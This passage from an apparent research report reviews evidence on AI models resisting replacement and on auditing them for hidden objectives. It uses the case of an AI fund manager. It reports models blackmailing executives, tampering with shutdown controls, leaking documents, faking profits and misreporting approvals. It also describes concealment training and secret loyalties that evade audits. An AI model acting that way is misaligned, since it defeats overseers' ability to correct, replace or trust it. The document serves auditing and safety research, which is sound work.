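No model blackmailed anyone when it faced neither a threat of replacement nor a conflict with its assigned goal, so the two factors did cause the behaviour. When replacement did not threaten its assigned goal, GPT-4.1 almost never resorted to blackmail, whereas Claude Opus 4 usually did. In a separate test, every model leaked confidential documents at least occasionally to serve an assigned goal, even when its own position was safe. Harmful behaviour by an AI fund manager would therefore not prove that it was trying to preserve itself.

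The scenario left the models few other options. It implied that colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind, that the rest of the board was out of reach, and that his likely successors agreed with him. The researchers had also revised the prompts repeatedly to make two Claude models misbehave more often. Fortune (2025) quotes them acknowledging that they "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm". The percentages show that models could respond to a threat in this way, but not how often they would do so in real use, where Anthropic knew of no such case.

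Outside critics have looked for simpler causes. thezvi's *Tales of Agentic Misalignment* reports a test by Wyatt Walls suggesting that the self-preservation depended on one line of the system prompt. According to The Jerusalem Post, Anthropic later attributed the behavior to models learning from internet text and fiction in which AI systems deceive people and try to survive. A manager that had learned to imitate those systems might entrench itself without calculating that doing so would help with any goal.

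The original rates are also out of date. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) write in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the blackmail tests. They found other kinds of misconduct in newer models, but they searched for scenarios that would produce it and advise caution in interpreting how often it occurred.

A model's response to unclear instructions can also look like resistance. Thorstad describes an experiment in which models working through math problems learned that asking for the next one would trigger their shutdown. Some of the most capable models usually managed to keep working. When researchers at Google DeepMind told three leading models exactly how to comply, the resistance disappeared. The models may have put the task ahead of an ambiguous warning, so an auditor should make sure the manager knows which instruction takes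 priority.

### When an honest option remains

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten newer models ordinary office and computing tasks that they could usually complete within the rules. In one, a model had to finish an analysis before the machine it was using went out of service, and could either request an extension or tamper with the shutdown controls. In another, it could pass information to the next shift through an approved queue or leave hidden notes for itself. Across seven tasks with eight versions each, the models took shortcuts such as these in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1 per cent). Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none.

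Removing the honest route made the largest difference, raising the number of shortcuts from 4 in 210 runs to 37. Wording that suggested the model's existence was at stake had no comparable effect, which suggests that task completion drove the shortcuts more than self-preservation did. The models' reports were not always reliable. One model reported that the finance department had approved an unauthorised transfer of another team's budget.

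In *Survive at All Costs*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to a fund's own work. They asked four models to prepare five years of a company's financial reports and warned that consecutive losses would lead to the model's dismissal. They also told the models that their work might not be fully monitored. All the reports for the two profitable years were accurate. Of the 60 reports for the three loss-making years, 31 showed false profits, and the models often overwrote the raw data as well.

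That result is worrying for a manager that keeps its own records, but each model did only five runs. The main comparison is also between good and bad years, not between models with and without the threat. A model might invent profits to please the board even if its position were safe. To separate the two explanations, auditors would have to show the manager the same losses and vary only their consequences.

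*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) kept the evidence fixed and varied the model's role. In 1,000 invented cases, a model compared the test scores of a system in use with those of a replacement that scored up to five percentage points higher on average. It decided each case twice, once as the existing system and once as the replacement. The self-preservation rate is the share of cases in which the model kept the existing system when playing the existing system, but chose the replacement when playing the replacement.

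The rate exceeded 40 per cent for 13 of the 23 models. It was 77.7 per cent for a version of Grok 4 Fast without extended reasoning, 61.3 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 3.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Models often invented switching costs that were not in the data when they played the existing system, but dismissed the same costs as negligible when they played the replacement. A fund's auditors should expect arguments like these, because changing managers does have costs that are easy to exaggerate.

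The baseline for comparison is 25 per cent, which a model would score by tossing a coin. Coin tosses would also lead models to vote against themselves in both roles equally often, but the researchers found this extremely rare. They also asked models to decide as outsiders. When the improvement was small, one model, gpt-oss-20b, usually kept the existing system even as an outsider, so some of its reluctance was ordinary caution. Since a prompt assigned the roles, models may also have been advocating for whichever side they were given.

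A low score doesn't establish good judgment either. When the researchers used real systems and published test results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to be replaced by nearly any competitor, including some with worse results. A manager like that would not entrench itself, but it might hand the fund to a worse successor.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviews 19 studies of models available up to mid-2025 and rates the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible". This rating means that the supporting evidence has serious limitations, not that the risk is small. None of the studies scored highly on whether its findings would carry over to real use. Applying the findings to a fund is harder still, because blackmail and tampering happen in minutes, whereas a manager could take years to fill a portfolio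 with assets that nobody else can value.

### Changing only the news of a successor

Auditors could look for that slower behaviour in the manager's ordinary decisions. They would run two copies of the whole manager on the same portfolio, prices and proposed deals, and send the orders to a simulator. One copy's documents would include board minutes reporting that a new system will take over in six months. The other copy's minutes would report that the fund will change its accounting software on the same date. The auditors would not ask either copy about the news.

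The auditors then compare what the two copies buy, how long they lock money up, what extra return they demand for doing so, and how usable their records are. As with favouritism, the auditors would need many different cases for adequate statistical power.

An honest manager should also react to news that it will be replaced, because a coming handover is a good reason to keep more cash and avoid starting ten-year projects that a successor might not want. Auditors should therefore predict the direction of a legitimate change before they run the test. If the copy that expects a successor shifts toward liquid assets, it is probably being prudent. If it buys more illiquid assets, or accepts less compensation for their illiquidity, entrenchment becomes a serious possibility.

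A manager that follows its mandate has a reason to resist being replaced by a worse system, so the minutes should say that the new system has the same mandate and did better in trials. The manager should also have an open way to object, such as a message to the board, since Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found far more rule-breaking when the honest route was closed. A manager that questions the trial results this way isn't entrenching itself.

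In a further version, the model would manage the same portfolio for a different system that is about to be replaced. If it bought the same illiquid assets there, its general views about handovers would explain the purchases better than concern for its own position. The auditors could also describe the successor as an updated version of the same model. In one of Migliarini and colleagues' tests, such a description cut a Qwen model's self-preservation rate from 76.6 to 67.9 per cent. A similar drop in the fund test would suggest that the manager distinguishes an upgrade from a rival. Auditors might also check whether it protects other systems, because Fortune (2026) reports University of California research in which models acted to preserve one another.

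If the difference remains after these checks, the news of a successor changed the manager's decisions in a way that made the manager harder to replace. That would justify keeping it out of decisions about its own succession, but it wouldn't establish a motive. The manager might be imitating stories about AI, or wrongly believe that the fund needs it. Examining its internals might help distinguish these explanations, though automated audits can also point wrongly to self-preservation.

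Finding no difference between the copies would be weaker evidence against self-entrenchment than it seems, even if the manager hadn't noticed the test. The instrumental argument applies before anyone announces a successor, because any manager can expect to be replaced eventually. A manager that had been entrenching itself from its first day might buy the same illiquid assets in both copies. Auditors would have to compare its portfolio with one chosen independently to detect this.

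## Auditing games: trying audit methods on models with planted objectives

Nobody knows how often the tests for favouritism and entrenchment would catch a hidden objective in practice, because nobody has an AI fund manager confirmed to have one. Researchers who study language models have the same problem, so they train a model to pursue a chosen objective and see whether auditors who don't know the objective can find it. This is called an auditing game, and the trained model is called a test model.

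### From planted objective to score

The organisers first plant an objective by training the model on examples of the behaviour they want, or on documents that describe a model behaving that way. They then check that the objective took hold, because otherwise the auditors would have nothing to find. At this stage the model's answers often reveal the objective when someone asks about it, so the organisers usually add concealment training, which teaches the model to respond with denials or evasive answers.

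The auditors receive the model, a fixed set of tools and limited time or computing. They then submit an answer, which the organisers mark against the truth. The organisers can also measure how much a tool helps by giving it to only some of the auditors. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) calls this improvement the tool's uplift. If auditors solve 35 per cent of games by talking to the model, and 50 per cent when they can also read its activations, reading activations has an uplift of 15 percentage points.

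### Four teams and one hidden objective

The model that put chocolate in sushi was the test model in an auditing game that Anthropic reported in March 2025. The researchers invented 52 flaws in reward models, including a bias towards chocolate, and used documents to teach Claude 3.5 Haiku that the flaws were real. They trained it to exploit 47 of them, and it also exploited the five they had held out for verification. The only thing the 52 behaviours had in common was the model's belief that reward models would score them highly, so the researchers concluded that it had learned a general objective of pleasing reward models, not just 47 separate habits.

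Four teams then investigated the model, three of them with a representative sample of its training data and one without. After a period of open investigation, the organisers told each team about one of the 52 behaviours. They asked what caused it and what else the model did for the same reason. To win, a team had to trace the behaviour to flaws in reward models and list the flaws. The three teams with training data won, and the team without it lost.

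The teams began with ordinary conversations with the model and found many oddities, but no explanation for them. When they asked the model to rate its own character, it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. Some teams used prefilling, which means writing the opening words of the model's answer for it. They made the opening look like private notes about what not to mention, and the model sometimes continued with a note to avoid mentioning reward models.

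Success in the game depended on finding the documents that described the flaws, which were a very small part of the training data. A team that found them could read the list of flaws in them or ask the model for all the information it had on the subject. The best team needed one researcher and 90 minutes. It gave the model a sentence about an AI with concerning behaviours, looked at which sparse-autoencoder features became active, and read the training texts that activated the same features most strongly.

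When the researchers put the same sentence into a search engine that ranks documents by meaning, it found the incriminating documents equally well. This weakened the initial impression that the method was extracting knowledge the model was hiding. But when they started from a suspicious recipe instead, the search engine returned only other recipes, whereas the model's features had pointed to reward models. The features were therefore most useful when the auditors had found an odd decision and had no idea what had caused it. A fund auditor looking at an unexplained purchase is in the same position.

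Only one team worked without the training data, and it may have been weaker in other ways, so the results don't show that auditors need training data to succeed. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance. It also points out that a real hidden objective may not come with a small set of documents that fully explains it. A manager that learned by accident to please its risk committee would have no such documents in its training data.

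Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the test model on Llama 3.3 70B, a model with public weights. When they trained it to prefer one answer over another, it also exploited the five flaws they had held back from training. It generalised less well when they only trained it to imitate good examples. Organisers who don't test a model on held-back flaws could therefore mistake a trained habit for a planted objective.

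The replication was also harder to audit. In the original study, 11.4 per cent of samples revealed something about the flaws when the researchers made the model continue a text that described the assistant in the third person, and 1.2 per cent did when they made it write the user's side of the conversation. Both techniques almost entirely failed on the replication after concealment training. The researchers found one feature that was active both when the model exploited a flaw and when it read the documents about the flaws, but it also responded to chemistry and other technical text. No auditors played against this model, so nobody knows whether they would have recognised the feature as a clue.

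### Auditors that can play more than once

A human team can play a given game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. In July 2025 Anthropic published results for AI agents, which can start afresh each time. One agent played the reward-model game with tools for conversation, data search and interpretability, and solved it in 13 per cent of runs. It tended to stick with an early hypothesis. When the researchers ran many copies in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, the success rate rose to 42 per cent.

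Pooling helped less than that increase suggests. If the runs had been independent, just four of them would have had a 43 per cent chance of including at least one correct solution. Either the copies tended to make the same mistakes, or the combining agent couldn't always tell which of them was right. The researchers had also used this game while developing the agent, so even the 42 per cent may overstate the agent's ability.

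Another agent had an easier job because the researchers told it which behaviour to look for. In 88 per cent of its runs, it wrote a test that correctly separated models with the behaviour from models without it. The two percentages are not directly comparable because the tasks are too different, but they suggest that auditors benefit greatly from having a specific suspicion.

### Fifty-six test models

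An audit tool that works on one test model may work only because of how that model was trained. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, therefore built 56 test models from Llama 3.3 70B, planting each of 14 behaviours in four ways. Half the models learned their behaviour from 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which a model displayed it. The other half learned from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Half of each group then received weaker concealment training, which showed the model evasive answers to copy. The rest received stronger training, which also showed it confessions to avoid.

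None of the 14 behaviours involves investing. One model subtly prefers Russia's interests when it discusses policy, and another promotes itself in its summaries. The closest to favouritism is a model that gives Anthropic researchers only praise and treats everyone else normally. Self-promotion is the only behaviour in the suite that might count as close to entrenchment.

Sheshadri and colleagues found that concealment training made models confess less often. Before it, models trained on documents confessed on about 51 per cent of test prompts, and models trained on demonstrations on about 9 per cent. After the stronger version of the training, these rates fell to about 2 and 1 per cent.

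The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It investigated until it had written 25,000 tokens (word fragments), then submitted up to ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Another language model judged the run a success if any guess was right. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each test model with each of 13 sets of tools. The agent could always talk to the test model. In some sets it could also prefill the model's answers, make the model write the user's messages, or have it continue plain text outside the chat format. In some sets the agent wrote every input for these three techniques itself, and in others a second model generated many varied inputs for it.

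| What the agent had besides chat | Access | Runs with a correct guess |
|---|---|---|
| Text continuation, assisted | Black-box | 58.0% |
| User's messages, assisted | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, assisted | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Nothing | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Any of the three techniques, unassisted | Black-box | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from another automated auditor | Black-box | 30.9% |
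| Activations shifted toward honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

The techniques helped a great deal when something else applied them, but added nothing on their own. Most of the gain, however, came from models trained on documents. Assisted text continuation found the behaviour in more than 80 per cent of runs on those models, perhaps because continuing a document closely resembles their training.

White-box tools raised the average success rate on models trained on documents with weaker concealment, from 40.2 per cent with chat alone to 46.9 per cent. They made almost no difference on models trained on demonstrations with weaker concealment. After stronger concealment training, they lowered success by an average of 3.5 points for models trained on documents and 3.8 points for those trained on demonstrations. The best-performing white-box tools were activation oracles and one form of steering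 (adding a pattern to the activations to change the output).

How the researchers trained a test model mattered about as much as which tool the agent had. Average success across tools was 51.3 per cent on models trained on documents with weaker concealment, and 22.2 per cent on models trained on demonstrations with stronger concealment. On the second group, the agent did worse with nine of the 12 additional tools than with chat alone, and no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 points. A fund manager with a planted loyalty could resemble either type, but an insider who wanted to hide the loyalty would have good reason to choose the type that is harder to audit.

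Success on AuditBench also means less than a finding in a real audit. An agent that names ten behaviours and gets one right has made nine false accusations, which the benchmark doesn't penalise. An auditor who knew the list of 14 could score 71 per cent by naming any ten of them without examining the model. The list is public, so newer auditing models may have been trained on it, and that alone could raise future scores.

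Some planted behaviours may also be too weak to find. Sheshadri and colleagues checked that all 56 models show their behaviour more than the untrained Llama does. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) applied a stricter standard to AuditBench models based on the smaller Qwen3-14B. A model had to show its behaviour in over half its answers to suitable prompts, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for its margin over the untrained model had to lie entirely above 20 percentage points. Only seven of 13 models passed. If an auditor fails to find a behaviour that rarely appears, the organisers are partly at fault.

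### Why good evidence did not become correct findings

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without the agent by checking whether its output contained enough information to identify the behaviour. Tools that did well on this test often failed to help the agent. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and traced it to three causes.

Agents neglected tools that worked. They never tried unassisted text continuation in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. Agents with the unassisted version succeeded in only about 15 per cent of runs on behaviours that the assisted version reliably exposed. Agents also used prefilling poorly, making the model begin with words it would probably have chosen anyway. A fund's auditors could make the same mistake by buying access to the manager's activations and then spending most of their time interviewing it.

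Poor evidence also drew agents away from productive work. The automated auditor in the table was Petri, a tool from Anthropic in which one model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour and another grades the result. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the test model about a third as often as agents without them. Half of the agents that read the summaries asked about ideas from them, such as self-preservation, which the other agents almost never raised. Steering a model toward honesty was worse, because it made models confess to faults they didn't have. Both results are reasons for caution when auditing a fund manager for entrenchment. A manager that admits under steering to wanting to keep its job may be no more entrenched than one that denies it.

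The remaining failures occurred when an agent had the right evidence but couldn't tell what it meant. One test model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected answers. The sparse autoencoder showed features about the format of programming competitions, which was a good clue, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code. Another model became steadily more excitable as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but agents reported it as flattery. Thinking of the right hypothesis is much harder than checking it against evidence. In a fund, the active features might include electrical equipment, government contracts and a family name, but the auditors would still have to guess that the family owned the transformer maker.

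These gaps may narrow as auditors improve, as the researchers expect. Their agent used a small model, and they held the tools' settings fixed after developing them on 12 of the test models. A white-box tool already made a large difference on one model, which quietly opposed AI regulation. The agent succeeded in one of 16 runs with chat alone, eight with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle. It succeeded in 15 with each of two assisted black-box tools. No white-box tool helped with the model that praised only Anthropic researchers, but when a different tool made that model write users' messages, it wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. This revealed the trigger condition, and the agent succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the versions with weaker concealment.

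### A loyalty that black-box audits missed

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, May 2026) examined secret loyalty to a politician, the kind of objective that a public fund has most reason to fear. The researchers made test models of three sizes that favoured one politician under a particular trigger condition and behaved normally otherwise. Their checks confirmed that the models had this loyalty. When the trigger was present, the models acted on it in about 70 per cent of test conversations, compared with at most 1 per cent when the researchers substituted a different politician.

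The researchers tried five fixed techniques: direct questions, two kinds of prefilling, text continuation, and having the model write the user's messages. They also varied how much the auditor knew. No technique detected anything when the auditor knew only that a model might have a hidden objective, or only that it might have a secret loyalty. Telling the auditor the trigger condition made no difference. Across all the trained models, these tests produced more than 3,000 answers and no confirmed detections, although they used only ten prompts per technique at each level of knowledge.

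When the auditor knew the beneficiary, direct questions revealed the loyalty in five of 30 answers (17 per cent) from the middle-sized model. That was the best result for any technique on any model, and many techniques still found nothing. Each percentage comes from 30 answers, so the differences between techniques may be due to chance.

Petri did little better until the researchers gave it both the beneficiary and the trigger. It could then provoke the loyal behaviour in 40 to 50 per cent of conversations with the main test models. But the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70 per cent of conversations before it was trained to be loyal. Extreme prompts produce extreme answers from ordinary models too, so an auditor who tested only the suspected model would have flagged one with no planted loyalty. To control for this, the researchers substituted four other politicians for the beneficiary.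 With the fixed techniques and full knowledge, they saw loyal behaviour in 18 per cent of answers about the true beneficiary and 4 to 8 per cent of answers about the others.

Screening the training data worked better. The researchers had a language model read 100 training conversations and rate how concerning each one was. When an eighth of the data was planted, seven conversations got the highest rating, and five of them were planted. When about 3 per cent was planted, three got the highest rating, and one of them was planted. The method finds only some of the planted conversations, since the first sample should have contained about 12, but finding one is enough to start an investigation.

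Screening would probably work less well for a fund. The planted conversations encouraged harmful acts, which a reader notices, but a training document praising the transformer maker's order book looks like ordinary financial analysis. Lamerton and Roger also warn that a more sophisticated attacker could write data that passes inspection. They didn't test any white-box tools, so their results don't show whether access to the models' internals would have exposed the loyalty.

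### Every investable firm as a suspect

Lamerton and Roger suggest that an auditor could test possible beneficiaries and trigger conditions one pair at a time, using other candidates as controls. They think a complete search would take too many conversations if the lists are long. Each pair might need 20 automated conversations, so testing 1,000 beneficiaries with 20 triggers would take 400,000.

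Nobody has tried this on a fund, so the rest of this argument is inference. Because the mandate defines what the manager may buy, a fund auditor has something close to a complete list of the firms the manager might be loyal to, which an auditor of a general-purpose chatbot lacks. The fund auditor can also replace long conversations designed to extract a confession with matched-name trials, each of which needs only a single decision. The auditor can therefore test for loyalty to each firm on the list, using the other firms as controls.

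By the earlier estimate, an auditor would need nearly ten million trials to test 1,000 firms for a favour that raised the buy rate from 50 to 55 per cent. Testing in two rounds would take roughly 1.3 million, but the chance of identifying the favoured firm would fall from 80 to 70 per cent. In the first round, the auditor puts each firm's name on the same 600 varied files and keeps the 100 firms with the highest buy rates. A firm with a five-point favour has about an 88 per cent chance of being among them. In the second round, the auditor tests those 100 on new files, with about 3,700 trials for each firm and as many for its comparison.

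The beneficiary may be a person or a private company that doesn't appear on the list. In that case, auditors could look for a pattern among the firms the beneficiary owns. Suppose a manager adds two points to the buy rate of each of ten firms with the same owner. After 600 files per firm, each firm's result would be about one standard error above normal, too small to notice, but the average for the ten firms would be about three above. Auditors would need good records of who owns what. They would also need to choose the groups before seeing the results, or they will find some group that stands out by chance.

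The search could still miss a loyalty that depends on a trigger. In Lamerton and Roger's fixed tests, knowing the beneficiary raised the detection rate to at most 17 per cent, partly because the auditor still had to guess when the loyalty applied. A fund auditor who had reduced the list to 100 firms could test many possible triggers by writing them into the firms' files. But if the model favours a firm only when the trigger is present, that firm's buy rate wouldn't rise in the first round, so the auditor would have to include the most likely triggers from the start.

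### False alarms on clean models

AuditBench measures how often an auditor finds a planted behaviour, but not how often the same auditor reports one in a model with nothing planted in it. To measure this false-positive rate, the organisers have to include such models.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) ran a small auditing game in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, for instance by deleting data, and mixed them with two versions that they hadn't trained to sabotage. An automated auditor ran about 2,100 test conversations and wrote reports. A human researcher then had two hours to classify the five models. He got all of them right, which someone tossing a coin for each model would do one time in 32. He put the probability of sabotage above 97 per cent for the saboteurs and below 50 per cent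 for the other two.

The automated auditor alone had exposed only one saboteur. It had flagged incriminating conversations for the other two, but these were lost when it averaged the scores and summarised thousands of conversations. The human found them by reading the highest-scoring conversations. Averaging would be just as dangerous in a fund, where it could hide a few favours among thousands of ordinary trades. One of the clean models gave a false report when acting as a monitor, which a real audit would have had to follow up. The game was also easy in one important respect, because the researchers hadn't trained the saboteurs to conceal anything.

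A larger trial used numerical prediction models, which are closer to a fund's forecasting models than chatbots are. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, trained eight models to predict what would happen to stroke patients. They made 24 flawed copies, some of which underestimated the risk for a certain group of patients. A forecasting model that underestimated the risk of one owner's companies would have much the same flaw. The auditor, GPT-6 Astra, could only enter patients' details and see the predictions.

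The auditor found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs and listed it first in 68 of those. It missed one flaw, the smallest of its kind, in all three attempts. It also reported at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs on the clean models. Most of the reports that failed the researchers' checks described real irregularities that were too small to matter, but 15 per cent of all checkable reports described something the researchers couldn't find.

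The researchers also wrote a simple program to look for the flaws, and it found all 24. They already knew which three kinds to look for, and their instructions to GPT-6 Astra described those kinds too. The result is encouraging for detecting favouritism, because a fund can say in advance what that fault would look like and write a program to search the forecasts for it. It is less encouraging for detecting entrenchment, which could take forms that nobody has listed.

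### A game for fund managers

No published game has tested whether auditors can detect favouritism or entrenchment in an investment system. The design proposed below combines features of the existing games.

The organisers would start with the AI fund manager that the fund intends to use, including its prompts, forecasting models and optimiser, and connect it to a simulated market. They would prepare 120 versions, 40 with planted favouritism, 20 with planted entrenchment and 60 clean. Using many clean versions would help rule out a high rate of false alarms. If auditors examined two clean versions and accused neither, their true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 78 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. If they again made no false accusations, the limit would be 31 per cent with eight clean versions and just under 5 per cent with 60.

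To test for favouritism, each manager would favour a different firm from the list of permitted investments. Some would always do so, and others only after a trigger such as a takeover bid. The strength of the bias should vary, from doubling the firm's share of the portfolio to raising it by a twentieth. The organisers would plant the bias in the language model in most cases, but in a forecasting model in some, to see whether auditors look there.

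Some managers with planted entrenchment would accept lower returns on hard-to-sell assets only after reading that a successor is coming, and others would accept them from their first day. The two-copy test with news of a successor should catch the first group but may miss the second, and the game would show how often auditors find the second group by other means. Planting the behaviour is probably necessary, because it may otherwise be too rare to study. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) tried to provoke resistance to shutdown in pilot experiments with Petri, but they dropped the effort because they saw so little resistance.

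The organisers would verify each planted objective by testing held-out behaviours, as Anthropic did. If they train a manager to buy the transformer maker's shares, they should check whether it also buys the firm's bonds and votes for its directors, which they didn't train it to do. If they train a manager to prefer assets that are hard to sell, they should check whether it also recommends longer gaps between reviews of its own performance. A manager that passes these checks has learned something more general than the trained behaviour. The organisers would also run matched-name tests to measure how strong each preference is. A strict rule like the 20-point margin in the Qwen check would exclude the subtle preferences that a fund most needs to know about, so the game should include weak preferences as long as the organisers run enough trials to confirm them.

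The organisers would then train the managers to justify every purchase by the mandate. AuditBench gives good reason to vary the training, using documents for some managers and demonstrations for others, and to vary how strongly the managers conceal their objectives. Narrow training can leave traces that auditors could detect without understanding the objective, so the clean managers need the same amount of training on harmless fund documents. Some clean managers should also have an innocent tilt, such as a general preference for large companies or a mandate that openly favours long-term property. Reporting such a tilt as a hidden objective would count as a false alarm.

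The organisers would randomly assign auditors to one of three levels of access: the manager's decisions alone, those decisions plus the training data, or both plus the model's internals. Random assignment avoids the weakness of Anthropic's game, in which a single team went without data. Treutlein and colleagues allowed two hours for five models, but a whole fund manager would probably take longer to examine. At two hours each, one person could examine all 120 in six working weeks, and AI agents could repeat the exercise many times.

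The organisers should prepare the agents' instructions as carefully as the managers. Slater and colleagues gave Petri's auditor different background material and compared how much cheating it provoked on coding tasks, scored from 1 to 10. Records of the target model's earlier tests raised one average score from 1.7 to 6.1, and a short description of those tests, without the records, produced most of the increase. An example of real code to work from lowered another score from 4.8 to 1.3. The organisers should therefore test the agents' instructions on spare managers and then leave them unchanged for the whole game.

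For each manager, auditors would submit a single answer giving the probability that the manager has a hidden objective, the kind of objective, any beneficiary, the trigger, and an estimate of how much money the objective moves. They would not get the ten guesses that AuditBench allows, because a public auditor who named ten firms to catch one would wrongly accuse the other nine. The organisers would score detection, identification and false alarms separately, and keep the list of planted objectives secret until every auditor had finished.

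They could then plot the share of planted favours that auditors found against the size of the favour, with a separate curve for each level of access. If auditors with black-box access found nearly all the five-point favours but almost none of the one-point favours, the fund would know roughly how large a favour such an audit could miss. If the curve for white-box access were no higher, the fund would have little reason to pay for that access until the tools improved.

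## Probes for deceptive statements, compared with reading the model's reasoning

A manager that hides its objective still has to justify its decisions to the fund, and some of what it writes may be false. Catching it in a lie would give auditors a decision to investigate, though it wouldn't tell them what the objective was. Researchers have mainly tried to catch lies by language models either by training probes on the model's activations or by having a second language model read the reasoning that many models write before they answer.

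### How a linear probe works

Researchers start with a set of answers that they know to be honest and another that they know to be deceptive. They run each answer through the model and record the activations at one layer, which gives a list of several thousand numbers, h. A standard statistical method, logistic regression, then finds the weights w and the constant b that best separate the two sets in the formula

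p = σ(w·h + b)

w·h means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the total into a score between 0 and 1. For example, a total of 0 gives 0.5 and a total of 3 gives 0.95. Researchers call such a probe linear because the total is a weighted sum of the activations.

The probe flags every answer that scores above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more lies but raises more false alarms. A common choice is the score that only 1 per cent of ordinary answers exceed. A score of 0.95 doesn't mean the answer is 95 per cent likely to be a lie, because the training data usually contains about as many lies as honest answers, and a fund's records presumably do not.

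The detection rate is the share of deceptive answers that the probe flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of honest answers that it flags. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of honest answers that the probe doesn't flag. A probe with 95 per cent detection and a 1 per cent false-positive rate scores 0.97, while one that flags nothing scores 0.5. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random deceptive answer scores higher than a random honest one, so 1 is a perfect ranking, 0.5 is chance and 0 is a fully reversed ranking. It doesn't depend on the threshold for flagging an answer.

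### A model that concealed insider trading

Much of the later work starts from probes that the AI safety organisation Apollo Research built for Llama 3.3 70B. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained them on two kinds of simple material, role-playing scenarios and contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) explain in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that, for the second kind, the researchers give the model the same factual sentence twice, telling it once to pretend to be an honest person and once to pretend to be a deceptive one. They discard the last five tokens, so that the text stops at, for example, "The blue whale is the", before it becomes true or false, and the probe can learn only from the effect of the instruction.

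Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested whether such probes also worked in more realistic cases. In one, a model concealed insider trading, the closest this research comes to a misleading memo about an investment. In another, a model deliberately did badly on safety tests. The probes' AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. With the threshold set to flag 1 per cent of unrelated chat, the probe detected 95 to 99 per cent of the deceptive answers. The researchers still considered this insufficient as a robust defence.

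The detection rates may be too high. In *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found an apparent error in the published code. The code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens, although the probe judged each answer by its average score. Correcting this lowered detection on the role-playing test from 96 to 73.2 per cent, but doesn't affect the AUROC figures.

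Results on a much smaller model were also weaker. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on role-playing answers from Llama 3.1 8B and applied it to two versions of the insider-trading test. It scored 0.706 on one and 0.874 on the other, while probes trained on insider-trading answers scored 0.936 and 0.950. The activations therefore contained some information that the probe trained on role-play missed.

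### Lies that come from training

In the experiments above, an instruction or a scenario led the model to deceive. A manager that acquired a hidden objective in training might lie without any prompting, and Cooney and colleagues tested whether detectors still work then.

The researchers define a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false, which makes lies difficult to train into a model. A model trained to say that the sky is green might believe it or might produce the words by reflex. The researchers reviewed seven families of existing test models, including those in AuditBench, and found limited evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said.

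They therefore trained 13 new test models, based on two Qwen models, that reason openly about a secret and then deny it. One believes that the user is a woman. When asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, it uses feminine endings. When asked whether it knows the user's gender, it reasons that it does and should deny it, then answers that it has no such information. Another deliberately gets maths questions wrong when they are in English. It was also tested on maths questions unlike those in its training, including a puzzle in the style of a hedge-fund interview, and reasoned about getting them wrong on 94 per cent of them.

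The researchers compared four detectors on these models and on models prompted to lie about trivia. The first was the Apollo probe. The second, the Did-You-Lie probe, read the model's activations at its yes-or-no answer to "did you lie in the last message?" For the third, the researchers asked 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions after a suspicious answer and looked for a pattern in how strongly the model leaned towards yes or no. The fourth was a judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, which read the whole conversation and the model's reasoning, but not any prompt telling the model to lie. The judge rated its confidence that the model had lied from 0 to 10, and the researchers counted 8 or more as a lie.

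| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained-in lies |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Judge that reads the reasoning | 0.95 and 0.97 on the two Qwen models | 0.82 |

The figures are medians except where the table gives the two Qwen models separately. Both probes still had an AUROC of 0.75 on the trained-in lies, so they usually scored a lie above an honest answer. Part of the problem was probably the threshold, which the researchers had set using ordinary chat. A fund's auditors could set it using the fund's own documents, but with an AUROC of 0.75 the probes would still make many mistakes.

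The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 when a prompt told an ordinary Qwen model to keep the secret about gender. Since the probe could detect lies on this subject, its earlier failure probably came from the training. The Apollo probe scored only 0.50 even on the prompted version.

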